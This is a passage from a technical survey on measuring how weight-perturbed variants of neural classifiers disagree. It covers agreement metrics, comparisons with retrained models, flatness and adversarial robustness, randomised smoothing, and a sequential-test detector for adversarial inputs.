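where the bracket counts 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. A tester can average this over all pairs of variants or compare each variant with the original, and should state which. Two variants that each differ from the original on 1% of inputs may differ from each other on anything from 0 to 2%. Kim and colleagues use the same name for another quantity, the share of inputs on which some of 20 mutants are right and others wrong. That share can only grow as mutants are added.

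Less accurate models have more room to disagree with the original. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, therefore divide a sampled model's disagreement with the original by the sampled model's error rate. A disagreement rate of 5% gives 0.5 for a model with a 10% error rate and 0.125 for one with a 40% error rate. They plot this ratio against accuracy. Such a plot is a good way to choose a noise scale, because the tester can follow the curve as noise increases and stop where accuracy falls quickly for little extra diversity.

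Label counts miss any change too small to alter a label. Total variation captures these changes by comparing the predicted probabilities $p$ and $q$ of two models, taking half the sum of the absolute differences over all classes:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{c} |p_c - q_c|$$

If a variant lowers the probability of the chosen class from 0.9 to 0.6 and spreads the lost 0.3 over the other classes, the label stays the same, but the total variation distance between the original model's output and the variant's is 0.3.

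The two measures are closely related in practice. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested 802 copies of 19 language models, each altered by Gaussian weight noise or one of eight forms of compression. The share of positions at which the most likely next token (a word or part of one) changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation. Many papers instead report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is harder to interpret. Doubling a small amount of noise roughly doubles the number of changed labels but quadruples this divergence, and the conversion between them varied about fourfold across models and texts. At equal divergence on the same model and text, all nine kinds of alteration changed the most likely token at nearly the same number of positions. Compression is therefore a reasonable guide to how many labels weight noise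 will change, but perhaps not to which ones.

Felicio also found that rounding scores to 16 bits left the top two tokens exactly tied at a median of 1.16% of positions. At the smallest perturbations, these ties accounted for most of the changes. A very low disagreement rate may therefore come from the number format.

A third kind of measure looks inside the network. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two models represent the same inputs at a given layer. The tester runs $N$ inputs through both models and records the layer's outputs in matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input and one column per neuron, then subtracts each column's mean. The linear version is

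$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of representations match up to a rotation and an overall change of scale, and close to 0 if they have almost nothing in common. In words, it asks whether inputs that are similar to each other in one model are also similar in the other.

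CKA can't replace the disagreement rate, because variants with noise only in the last layer have a CKA of exactly 1 at every earlier layer, however often their labels differ. The choice of similarity measure can also change the conclusion. *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) compared how 14 language models internally arrange 75 behaviours, such as answering in French. More capable pairs of models were more alike under two other measures, but not under CKA.

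### Noisy copies compared with retrained models

These measures can show whether noisy copies differ as much as separately trained models do. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) make one of the most direct comparisons in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, which studies counterfactual explanations. These explanations tell a person what would have to change for a model to decide differently, such as how much less debt would get a loan approved. Such advice is useless if it stops working when the lender updates the model, so they measured how much different kinds of updates change a model.

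They used four tabular datasets, on breast cancer, diabetes, wine quality and home-equity loans. For each dataset, they trained five small networks from different initial weights, each with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. They then made eight kinds of changed models from every network, with 25 models of each kind, for a total of 4,000. They compared each changed model with its original on the full test set. For the noisy copies, they drew a random direction in weight space and scaled it so that the largest change to any parameter equalled a chosen radius, from 0.001 to 0.05.

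| Change to the model | Labels changed | Mean change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Training data resampled with replacement | 4.92% | 0.039 |
| Different width or depth | 4.69% | 0.038 |
| New initial weights | 4.57% | 0.036 |
| 1 to 10% of training labels flipped | 3.69% | 0.045 |
| Different training settings | 3.10% | 0.028 |
| Training data added | 2.18% | 0.017 |
| 1 to 10% of training data deleted | 1.87% | 0.014 |
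| Small random parameter changes | 0.95% | 0.007 |

Retraining from new initial weights changed nearly five times as many labels as adding noise, which changed 0.95% on average. That average covers radii that differ fifty-fold and has a standard deviation of 1.17 points, so the largest radii probably changed many more labels. The experiments used small networks on two-class problems, so the exact ratio will not carry over to image classifiers.

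Even if a tester raised the noise until it also changed 4.57% of labels, the copies would not be equivalent to retrained models, because the changes may fall on different inputs. One explanation method in the study checks its advice against random parameter changes. On the breast cancer data, its advice held in 94% of cases when such noise was added to the model, but in only 11% when the model was retrained from new initial weights.

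Fort and colleagues had found a similar gap on images, with networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They sampled models around one trained solution in four ways, including random directions and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons. Independently trained networks disagreed more than equally accurate samples from any of the four methods. The gap widened on harder problems and with stronger networks, which suggests that it is not limited to small models.

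It would therefore be a mistake to treat 500 noisy copies as 500 independent opinions. If the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$, the average error of $n$ models is only as informative as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 500 copies are worth about two independent models, and with 0.9 they are worth 1.1. Adding copies barely helps, since the number can never exceed $1/\rho$.

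### Perturbed language models that specialise

Large language models seem at first to contradict this. Gan and Isola tested 500 noisy copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models on seven tasks covering mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. They ranked the copies on each task and calculated what they call spectral discordance:

$$\mathcal{D} = 1 - \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{j \neq k} C_{jk}$$

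Here $M$ is the number of tasks and $C_{jk}$ is the correlation between the rankings on tasks $j$ and $k$. $\mathcal{D}$ would be 0 if the copies ranked in the same order on every task, and 1 if their rankings on different tasks were unrelated. Discordance rose steadily with model size, and individual copies tended to improve on some tasks while getting worse at others.

Part of this may be measurement error. When copies differ little in true skill, luck on the test questions determines much of the ranking, and luck on one task is unrelated to luck on another, which pushes $\mathcal{D}$ towards 1. Repeating the ranking on fresh questions would show how much of the specialisation is stable. Some of it does carry over to new questions. Gan and Isola selected the best 50 of 3,000 copies of a 3-billion-weight model and let them vote on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Of the vote's 86.7% accuracy,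 12.3 points came from problems the original had got wrong, and 19.0 points came from problems it had solved but answered in the wrong format.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the search on 18 models. They made 300 noisy copies of each, kept the 20 that scored highest on one set of questions, and retested those on another. On GSM8K, they found at least one copy with a lasting improvement in 12 of the 18 models, but on average only a fifth of the selected copies still beat the original. Their explanation is that much of what fine-tuning teaches a model amounts to adding the same vector to its internal signals for every input, and random noise sometimes produces a similar shift. The search succeeded in 17% of cases for behaviours that tolerate a wide range of shifts, and in none for those with the narrowest range.

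Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, leave the weights unchanged and add a random constant to each output score. This matched or outperformed perturbing all the weights on most reasoning tasks. In their vision experiments, perturbing the weights added little.

These results matter for robustness because copies can differ in skill and still share the same adversarial weaknesses. A task score averages over many ordinary inputs, whereas an attacker looks for the particular change to one input that lowers the margin fastest. Suppose a variant differs from the original only by a constant $b_c$ added to the score of each class. Its margin between classes $i$ and $j$ is then

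$$z_i(x) - z_j(x) + b_i - b_j$$

The constants disappear when an attacker takes the gradient with respect to $x$. The variant may give quite different answers, but the same changes to the input still push it towards a given wrong label, though they may need to be slightly larger or smaller. Real weight noise also alters the gradients, but task scores do not measure by how much. To measure how much the variants differ in their adversarial weaknesses, the tester has to make adversarial examples on one variant and count how many transfer to the others. The difference between varied answers and varied weaknesses also matters when choosing diverse variants for an attack.

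### Sampling equally accurate models

Another line of research makes the accuracy check part of the definition. The *Rashomon set* of a model with weights $w^*$ contains every model of the same type whose loss $L$ is nearly as low:

$$\{\, w : L(w) \le L(w^*) + \epsilon \,\}$$

Models in this set can give the same person different decisions, and since they are about equally accurate, there may be no good reason to prefer one. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (Hsu et al., 2024) samples the set by multiplying trained weights by random numbers, which are either zeros and ones or Gaussian with mean 1 and variance $\alpha$. The Gaussian version is proportional noise with $\lambda = \sqrt{\alpha}$, except that all the weights leaving a neuron share one multiplier.

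They prove how the noise competes with accuracy in a simple case, a linear model with a penalty of strength $r$ on large weights. On suitably standardised data, the probability that a noisy copy falls outside the Rashomon set is at most

$$\frac{(1 + r)\,\alpha M}{\epsilon}$$

where $M$ is an upper limit on the sum of the squared weights. Halving the noise variance or doubling the permitted loss halves this bound.

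Their experiments on six small financial and medical datasets used networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. Gaussian noise with $\alpha$ up to 0.6, or $\lambda$ up to 0.77, changed accuracy by less than 1%, whereas VGG19 tolerated only $\lambda = 0.03$ at a similar accuracy floor. Within the same loss limit, noisy copies usually revealed more conflicting predictions than retrained models, and adding Gaussian noise produced each model 29 to 306 times faster than retraining.

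Kostrzewa and Zięba's seemingly opposite result came from a different kind of test. They fixed a few small radii, while Hsu and colleagues increased the noise as far as the loss limit allowed. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that in very large networks their copies may stay close to the original and reveal less than retraining. They suggest retraining a few models and perturbing each of them. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) had already done this in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, to make explanations more consistent. They found that the effect depended critically on which layer received the noise. For robustness testing, making many variants of each of a few retrained models seems a better use of computing time than making a very large number of variants of one model.

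### How many variants are enough

Suppose a tester runs $n$ variants on an input and none of them changes its label. The true label change rate, the share $p$ that would change over endless draws of the noise, could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no change in $n$ independent draws is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

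$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The bound is about 6% with 50 variants and 0.6% with the 500 that Wang and colleagues used to measure label change rates. Halving the bound takes twice as many variants. If some labels do change, the precision improves more slowly. A measured rate of 10% from 500 variants has a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 points, and halving that margin takes four times as many variants.

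The bound applies to one input, one recipe and one noise scale. It assumes that each variant has its own seed and that the tester fixed $n$ before testing. If the tester filters variants by accuracy, the bound applies only to those that pass. A claim about many inputs at once needs a wider bound. With 500 variants, a bound that holds for all of 1,000 unchanged inputs together with 95% confidence is about 2%.

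The bound also does not cover models that the tester did not sample. Kostrzewa and Zięba count their five separately trained originals as the independent units, however many changed copies they made from each. If a label stays the same in 500 noisy copies of one network, the rate of change under that noise is probably below 0.6%. If it stays the same in five retrained networks, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 45% on the share of retrained networks that would change it.

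## Why variants disagree on an input, and what agreement leaves open

A variant changes a label when the noise pushes the margin below zero. How often this happens depends on the size of the margin and how sensitive it is to changes in the weights. For small noise, a short formula combining the two accounts for most of the disagreement that testers see. The formula also shows how an attacker can produce a wrong label on which nearly all the variants agree.

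### How likely a variant is to change a label

Write $m(w)$ for the margin on one fixed input, as a function of the weights $w$. Adding equal Gaussian noise $\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$ changes it to approximately

$$m(w + \epsilon) \approx m(w) + \nabla_w m \cdot \epsilon$$

The gradient $\nabla_w m$ lists how much the margin changes per unit change in each weight. The last term adds up independent normal numbers, each multiplied by one entry of the gradient, so it is itself normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma\|\nabla_w m\|$. The runner-up overtakes the chosen label when this term falls below $-m$, which gives

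$$P(\text{label changes}) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{-m}{\sigma\,\|\nabla_w m\|}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. If the margin is two standard deviations, about 2.3% of variants change the label. At one standard deviation the figure is 16%, and as the margin approaches zero it approaches 50%.

How often noise changes an input's label depends on the ratio of the margin to its gradient norm, $m/\|\nabla_w m\|$, not on the margin alone. This ratio is roughly the distance in weight space from the network to the nearest one that has a tie on that input. An input with a margin of 4 and a gradient norm of 40 therefore changes label as often as one with a margin of 0.4 and a gradient norm of 4.

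The same reasoning applies to proportional noise, which gives a standard deviation of $\lambda\sqrt{\sum_i (w_i\,\partial m/\partial w_i)^2}$. If only a random fraction $\rho$ of the weights receives noise, the standard deviation is multiplied by about $\sqrt{\rho}$. The formula does not suit redrawn weights, because they change too much.

One backward pass through the network gives the gradient, so before making any variants, a tester can predict how often an input's label will change. Comparing this prediction with the rate measured on a few hundred variants takes little compute and shows whether the noise is small enough for the formula to apply.

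### A linear example

For example, a linear classifier with 100 weights of 0.1 and no bias answers "yes" if its score, the weighted sum of its inputs, is positive and "no" otherwise. An input with 60 coordinates at 1 and 40 at −1 has norm 10 and a score of 0.1 × (60 − 40) = 2. Because the score is linear in the weights, its gradient with respect to them is the input, so adding noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ to the weights changes the score by a standard deviation of exactly 0.1 × 10 = 1.

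Suppose "yes" is correct and remains correct after small changes. An attacker who wants a "no" lowers every coordinate by the same amount:

| Change to each coordinate | Score | Norm of the input | Label | Variants that change the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 10 | yes | 2.3% |
| −0.21 | −0.1 | 9.8 | no | 46% |
| −0.3 | −1 | 9.85 | no | 15.5% |
| −0.4 | −2 | 10 | no | 2.3% |

The attacker needs a change of just over 0.2 to cross the boundary. If they stop there, almost half the variants change the label, and the input stands out. If they go on to 0.4, the altered input has the same label change rate as the clean one, and no number of variants will separate the two. Disagreement detects closeness to a decision boundary, so it detects adversarial inputs only when they lie close to one.

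Wang and colleagues explain their detector by saying that attacks try to change the input as little as possible, so most stop soon after crossing the boundary. But this depends on the attack, and the C&W attack already has a setting, $\kappa$, that demands a larger margin for the wrong label. The limit on how much the attacker can change the input matters more. In the example, the variants are excellent detectors if changes are limited to 0.21, mediocre at 0.3, and useless at 0.4 against an attacker who makes the largest change allowed.

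### Where the formula fails

The approximation ignores products of two or more noise terms, which accumulate in deep networks. A crude model of a deep network is a product of 19 weights, each with independent proportional noise. At $\lambda = 0.03$, the value that suited VGG19, the first-order formula gives the product a relative standard deviation of 0.131, which matches the exact value to three decimals. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the formula gives 2.2, but the exact value is 8.3. Real networks also contain ReLU units that switch on or off as the noise grows, and each switch changes the gradient.

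Having many classes causes a different error, because the formula includes only the runner-up. Suppose nine rival classes are equally far behind and each has a 2.3% chance of overtaking the chosen label. The chance that at least one overtakes it is between 2.3% and 20.5%, depending on how the noise in their scores is correlated. With 1,000 classes, the formula can underestimate this chance by much more.

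Very low predicted rates are also unreliable. The predicted rate falls by a factor of more than 40 between three and four standard deviations, so a modest error in the gradient or a slightly non-normal distribution can make a prediction of one in 10,000 meaningless.

### Evidence from rounded weights

Engineers often shrink a network for use on a phone by rounding its 32-bit weights to 16 or 8 bits, a step called quantisation. Like weight noise, rounding changes many weights slightly without retraining, though the changes are not random. If neighbouring stored values are $\Delta$ apart, rounding errors typically have a standard deviation of about $0.29\Delta$. For weights between −1 and 1 stored in 8 bits, that is about 0.0023.

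In *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) converted eight image and text classifiers with two industry tools, TensorFlow Lite and CoreML, and examined the inputs on which the original and converted networks disagreed. On most of these inputs, the top two probabilities were close. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the top probability was below 0.8 for about 80% of the disagreements, compared with 8% of a sample of inputs on which the networks agreed.

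They also trained a simple classifier to recognise disagreements from the gap between the top two probabilities, and measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen disagreement above a randomly chosen agreement. On the image data it did so 63% to 97% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The gap did better than three other measures of uncertainty in 27 of 30 comparisons.

The results were weakest for DenseNet-121, which classified wildlife photographs. Conversion to 8 bits had also reduced this network's accuracy the most, by 19 percentage points with one tool and 8 with the other. This fits the first-order account, in which a small margin predicts disagreement only when the change to the weights is small.

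Some disagreements fit this explanation less well. On CIFAR-10, 226 of them had a gap above 0.95 between the original network's top two probabilities, so its top score exceeded the second by more than 3.6. All of these came from TensorFlow Lite's 8-bit conversion. Hu and colleagues infer that the conversion moves the decision boundary a long way in some areas. Large gradients could also cause these disagreements, and the output probabilities alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

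Retraining provides another test. Hu and colleagues added the disagreement inputs to the training data, trained for a few more epochs (passes through the data), and converted the networks again:

| Network | Disagreements before | Old ones that remained | New ones | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 540 | 47 | 354 | 401 |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 536 | 100 | 380 | 480 |
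| ResNet-50 (wildlife) | 469 | 24 | 438 | 462 |
| DenseNet-121 (wildlife) | 3,834 | 2,230 | 1,094 | 3,324 |

Except on DenseNet-121, most of the old disagreements disappeared, which is unsurprising because the networks had by then trained on those images. New disagreements appeared because training that moves the decision boundary away from some inputs leaves it close to others. A tester who tries to repair a network by training it on the inputs its variants disagree on should therefore expect new disagreements, and should measure the improvement on images not used in the repair.

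### Disagreement without an attacker, and errors that all variants share

Some images are ambiguous. A badly written 4 may look enough like a 9 that people would disagree about it too, and a well-trained network should have a small margin on it. Disagreement among variants on such an image reflects real uncertainty about the label.

Unusual images are another common cause of disagreement. Training enlarges margins on inputs like those in the training data but does not directly enlarge them elsewhere. Hu and colleagues compared an MNIST network with its 8-bit version and found 14 disagreements on the 10,000 ordinary test images, but 542 after adding artificial fog to the same images. In 82% of their comparisons, the shifted data produced more disagreements than the original test set. Moving a camera from a laboratory to a foggy road could therefore set off a detector that had worked well on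 clean images, even without an attack.

Ordinary mistakes also tend to have small margins. Wang and colleagues found that misclassified test images changed label about as often as some kinds of adversarial example, although they made the variants for that measurement by inverting neurons, not by adding Gaussian noise. Flagging these mistakes helps someone who wants to send doubtful cases to a human, but they are false alarms for someone looking for evidence of an attack.

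Variants can also agree on a wrong answer. The noise has mean zero, so to first order the average margin across the variants equals the original network's margin. If the original network is confidently wrong, nearly all the variants will be wrong too. For example, a network might label every animal on snow as a wolf because most wolves in its training data stood on snow. Small random changes to the weights will seldom remove an association learned from thousands of images.

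Majority voting does not help much either, because $m$ is positive by definition and so the formula never gives a flip probability above 50%. In the linear example, 46% of the variants correctly output "yes" for the altered input with a score of −0.1, but a vote among many variants still almost always gives the wrong answer. A majority vote could correct an error only through effects that the first-order account leaves out, such as strong curvature or several competing classes.

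### Random changes and chosen changes

Agreement among variants shows that a label is stable under random changes to the weights. An adversarial example instead changes the input, and the change is chosen rather than random. Either difference alone means that stability under one kind of change doesn't imply stability under the other.

First, agreement among random variants doesn't rule out a smaller, deliberately chosen weight change that would alter the label. In the linear example, the shortest weight change that turns the clean input's "yes" into a tie has length 2/10 = 0.2. Random noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ on 100 weights has a typical length of 1, five times as long, yet it leaves the label unchanged in 97.7% of variants because most of the noise lies in directions that hardly affect the score.

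Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, derive a worst-case counterpart of the flip formula. If each last-layer weight may change by at most $\epsilon$, the margin between two classes changes by at most

$$2\epsilon\,\|z\|_1$$

where $z$ contains the outputs of the previous layer and $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of their absolute values. Gaussian noise on the same weights changes the margin by a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\|z\|_2$. If $z$ has 512 entries of 1, the worst-case change is $1{,}024\,\epsilon$ and the random one is $32\,\sigma$. With $\epsilon = \sigma$, an adversary who could edit the weights would therefore do 32 times as much damage as typical noise.

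When the noise is in an earlier layer, the bound is also multiplied by the largest row sum of each later hidden layer, so it can grow quickly with depth. An input whose margin exceeds the bound keeps its label in every model within the limit, including models the tester never sampled. The guarantee covers changes to the weights for that exact input, but does not extend to slightly different inputs.

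Random changes to the input are weak too, as the sum-of-products argument of Goodfellow and colleagues predicts. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that moving an input in a random direction very rarely produces an adversarial example in real networks. It also reports that networks with different initial weights have different weak spots. Copies made with random noise, however, are all centred on the same base model, which an attacker can use as a substitute for all of them.

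The second gap is between robustness to weight changes and robustness to input changes. To first order, the distance to the boundary is $m/\|\nabla_w m\|$ in weight space and $m/\|\nabla_x m\|$ in input space. The two gradients need not be large on the same inputs or in the same networks. For example, doubling an input to the linear classifier doubles both its score and its norm, so its label change rate stays the same, while its distance to the boundary in input space doubles.

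A classifier can become much easier to attack while its variants behave exactly as before. Suppose we give the classifier another 100 inputs, all equal to 0 on the clean example, with weights of −1. The clean score is still 2, and the label change rate is still 2.3% because noise on the new weights is multiplied by zero. But an attacker can now raise the new inputs while lowering the old ones, so changing each input by just over 0.018 is enough to turn "yes" into "no". Before, it took a change of 0.2, about eleven times as large.

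This can plausibly happen under proportional noise too. Most of an MNIST image is black, with pixel values of 0. Noise on a first-layer weight has no effect when the weight's input pixel is black, but an attacker can brighten that pixel.

### Flat minima and adversarial robustness

Researchers have studied a closely related property, flatness, for years. A trained network sits at a *flat minimum* if small changes to its weights hardly change its loss, and at a *sharp minimum* if they raise the loss quickly. How stable the network's labels are under weight noise is a rough measure of flatness, so if flatness were linked to adversarial robustness, testers would have a reason to take agreement as a good sign.

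Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, studied adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples generated as it trains. A network trained this way usually resists attacks on its training images far better than attacks on new ones. They found that this gap was smaller in networks whose loss on adversarial examples changed less when their weights were perturbed.

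They then trained for flatness directly. At each step, their method finds adversarial images, moves the weights in the direction that most increases the loss on those images, and computes the training update at the moved weights. On CIFAR-10, this raised a ResNet-18's test accuracy under a PGD attack from 52.79% to 55.39%.

Random noise was a poor substitute for moving the weights in the worst direction. A worst-direction change only 0.5% as large as the weights raised the adversarial loss sharply, whereas random noise had an obvious effect only when it was about as large as the weights. Training with random noise brought almost no improvement up to a relative size of 0.3, and robustness began to fall from about 0.6. Testers mostly create variants with noise well below these levels.

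Wu and colleagues found that stopping adversarial training early gave the flattest loss among the methods they compared, but not the best test robustness, because the network had not yet learned to resist attacks even on its training images. Pushing their own method too far also produced a flatter loss and lower robustness. They conclude that flatness narrows the gap between training and test robustness, which helps only if training robustness is high.

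Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, put numbers on the relationship. For a network with weights $w$, their average-case measure is

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(w+\nu,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right] - \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(w,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

This measure of flatness is how much a network's adversarial loss increases when random noise $\nu$ is added to its weights and the noisy network is attacked. The noise in each layer could be up to half as large as that layer's weights. Across many adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the measure had a correlation of 0.85 with adversarial loss. The correlation fell to 0.27 when flatness was measured on clean images, without the attack.

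The second figure matters more for most uses of variants, since testers usually run them on inputs without altering them. Getting the strong correlation requires attacking every noisy copy, and a tester willing to do that can instead attack the original and measure its robustness directly. The 0.85 correlation is also with adversarial loss, which can improve without the network labeling many more images correctly. One network in the study, which used a different activation function, was less flat than the baseline but made fewer errors under attack.

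*When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why the link is partial. Changing a linear layer's input has the same effect on its output as some change to its weights would have with the original input. The paper uses this to treat an adversarial example as a particular change to the last layer's weights. If the loss is flat around those weights, it can rise only slowly as the network's input changes, at least within a small radius. The size of that radius also depends on how quickly the earlier layers' output changes with the input, which last-layer flatness does not measure.

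They measure sharpness at a single input as

$$\kappa = \|w\|^2 \sum_j \hat{y}_j(1-\hat{y}_j) \sum_i \phi_i^2$$

where $w$ is the last layer's weights, $\hat{y}_j$ the predicted probability of class $j$, and $\phi$ the features that reach the last layer. The middle factor depends only on confidence. With two classes it is 0.5 when the network is undecided and about 0.02 when one class has a probability of 99%. Whether the confident answer is correct makes no difference.

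Walter and colleagues then tracked this sharpness along PGD attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. It peaked as the image reached the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising. By then the attack had moved the image into a wide, flat region where the network was confidently wrong. The label change rate in the linear example also rises and falls, from 2.3% to 46% and back to 2.3%. The match is indirect because Walter and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss, not label changes. Still, their result is good evidence that a standard attack can go well past the boundary even when it isn't designed to evade a detector.

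Another of their experiments shows that a flat loss may mean little. They multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50 without retraining. Larger factors kept the loss almost constant over a longer stretch of the attack, until it rose abruptly. Apart from the effect of biases, this scaling multiplies all the scores by the same positive number and leaves their order unchanged, so the flattened network gives every image the same label as before and the same adversarial examples fool it.

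In work on analog chips, Jacobson and colleagues found in 2026 that networks tolerate weight noise best when trained with more noise than they later encounter. At a test noise scale of 0.07, a ResNet-18 trained at the same scale labelled 59.4% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, and one trained at 0.08 reached 61.4%. The extra tolerance came with a drop of about two points in noise-free accuracy, compared with ordinary training. For small noise, they got better results from sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that moves the weights in the direction that increases loss fastest before each update.

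These are accuracies on ordinary images. They show that engineers can train a network whose variants agree more often than those of an ordinary network. Higher agreement doesn't establish that the network is more robust, though it may be. To find out, a tester would have to attack both networks with adversarial inputs.

### Why input noise can give a guarantee

One well-known defence does turn random noise into a guarantee against chosen changes. In *randomised smoothing*, the system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy with the same network, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning label has probability $p > 1/2$ under this noise, then no change to the input with an L2 norm below

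$$R = s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result of the vote. The result holds for any classifier, however deep or irregular. In practice the system has to estimate $p$ from a finite sample, so it uses a cautious lower limit and the guarantee holds with a stated confidence. The guarantee is also only that the label stays the same, which is no help if the label was wrong at the start.

The proof works because the attacker and the noise both change the input. Moving the input by $\delta$ moves the whole distribution of noisy inputs by $\delta$ without changing its shape. If $\delta$ is small compared with the noise, the old and new distributions overlap heavily, and the winning label's share cannot fall below $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|/s)$. This bound stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\| < R$.

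A vote over weight noise lacks this overlap. When an attacker changes the input, the distribution of noisy weights stays the same, but every variant now processes a different input. How much their answers change depends on how sensitive the variants are to inputs, which the original vote doesn't measure. The same theorem does guarantee that if a share $p$ of the variants agree on a label, no shift of the original weights shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change the vote on that same input. This could be useful against hardware faults, but it doesn't cover attacks that alter the images and leave the weights unchanged.

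In the linear example, 97.7% of variants agree on the clean input under weight noise of 0.1, so the vote doesn't change for weight shifts up to 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, the distance found earlier. Under input noise of standard deviation 1, agreement is also 97.7%, and the guarantee covers input changes up to an L2 norm of 2. When the 100 extra inputs with weights of −1 are added, agreement under weight noise stays at 97.7%, but agreement under input noise drops to 58% and the guaranteed radius shrinks from 2 to 0.2.

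## Using disagreement to flag adversarial inputs as they arrive

Variants can also be used to check inputs while a classifier is in use. If an attack moves an input just past the decision boundary, an unusually large share of the variants will disagree with the classifier's wrong label. Wang and colleagues built a detector on this idea. With Gaussian noise, it caught about 95% of the adversarial inputs in their MNIST tests and about 86% in their CIFAR-10 tests. It also wrongly flagged 9% of normal MNIST images and 21% of normal CIFAR-10 images, and none of the attacks was designed to evade it.

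### How the detector decides

The defender makes the variants in advance by redrawing a small random share of the original network's weights from each layer's distribution, and keeps the variants with at least 90% of the original's accuracy. When an input arrives, the original network labels it. The variants then label it one at a time, while a program counts how many have run, $n$, and how many gave a different label from the original's, $z$.

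After each variant's result, the detector uses a *sequential probability ratio test*, a method from Abraham Wald's 1947 book *Sequential Analysis*, to check whether the evidence is strong enough to stop. This takes less time than running every variant on every input, because a few dozen are enough to show that a label is very fragile.

The defender chooses a threshold $\varsigma_h$ for the label change rate and a small distance $\delta$ on either side of it. The test compares a rate just below the threshold, $p_1 = \varsigma_h - \delta$, with one just above it, $p_0 = \varsigma_h + \delta$, by computing

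$$r = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{z}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-z}$$

This ratio is how many times more probable the observed results would be at the lower rate than at the higher one. It starts at 1, falls with every label change, and rises with every variant that keeps the label. The detector flags the input as adversarial if

$$r \le \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

and passes it as normal if

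$$r \ge \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$$

Otherwise it runs another variant. Here $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of passing an input whose true label change rate is $p_0$ or more, and $\beta$ is the accepted chance of flagging one whose true rate is $p_1$ or less. Neither limit applies to rates between $p_1$ and $p_0$. A smaller $\delta$ narrows that gap but requires more variants.

$\alpha$ and $\beta$ limit errors in judging whether an input's label change rate is high or low, not in judging whether the input is adversarial. An adversarial input with a low rate therefore passes even when the test judges its rate correctly. Some normal images also have high rates, so false alarms can exceed $\beta$. In the MNIST experiments, $\beta$ was 5%, but the detector flagged 9.2% of normal images.

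Wang and colleagues describe recalculating the ratio only when a variant changes the label. A program that did this would never pass an input on which all the variants agree, so implementations should update the ratio after every variant.

### The test with the MNIST settings

When Wang and colleagues redrew 5% of the MNIST network's parameters, the average label change rate of normal images was 2.49%, with a 99% confidence interval of ±0.59 percentage points. They use the upper end of that interval, 3.08%, as the threshold. They set $\delta$ to a tenth of the threshold, or 0.308%, and both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.05. This gives $p_1 = 2.772\%$ and $p_0 = 3.388\%$. The detector flags an input when the ratio falls to 0.05/0.95, about 0.053, and passes it when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19.

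Each label change multiplies the ratio by 0.02772/0.03388, or 0.818. Each unchanged label multiplies it by 0.97228/0.96612, or about 1.0064, so one change cancels out about 32 unchanged labels. If no variant ever changes the label, the number needed to pass the input is

$$n = \frac{\ln 19}{\ln(0.97228/0.96612)} \approx 463$$

If half the variants change the label, the logarithm of the ratio falls by about 0.097 per variant on average, and it reaches the flagging threshold after about 30. The same calculation gives approximate figures for other rates:

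| Share of variants that change the label | Variants needed | Usual decision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 | flag |
| 50% | 30 | flag |
| 25.87% | 62 | flag |
| 2.49% | 2,450 | pass |
| 0% | 463 | pass |

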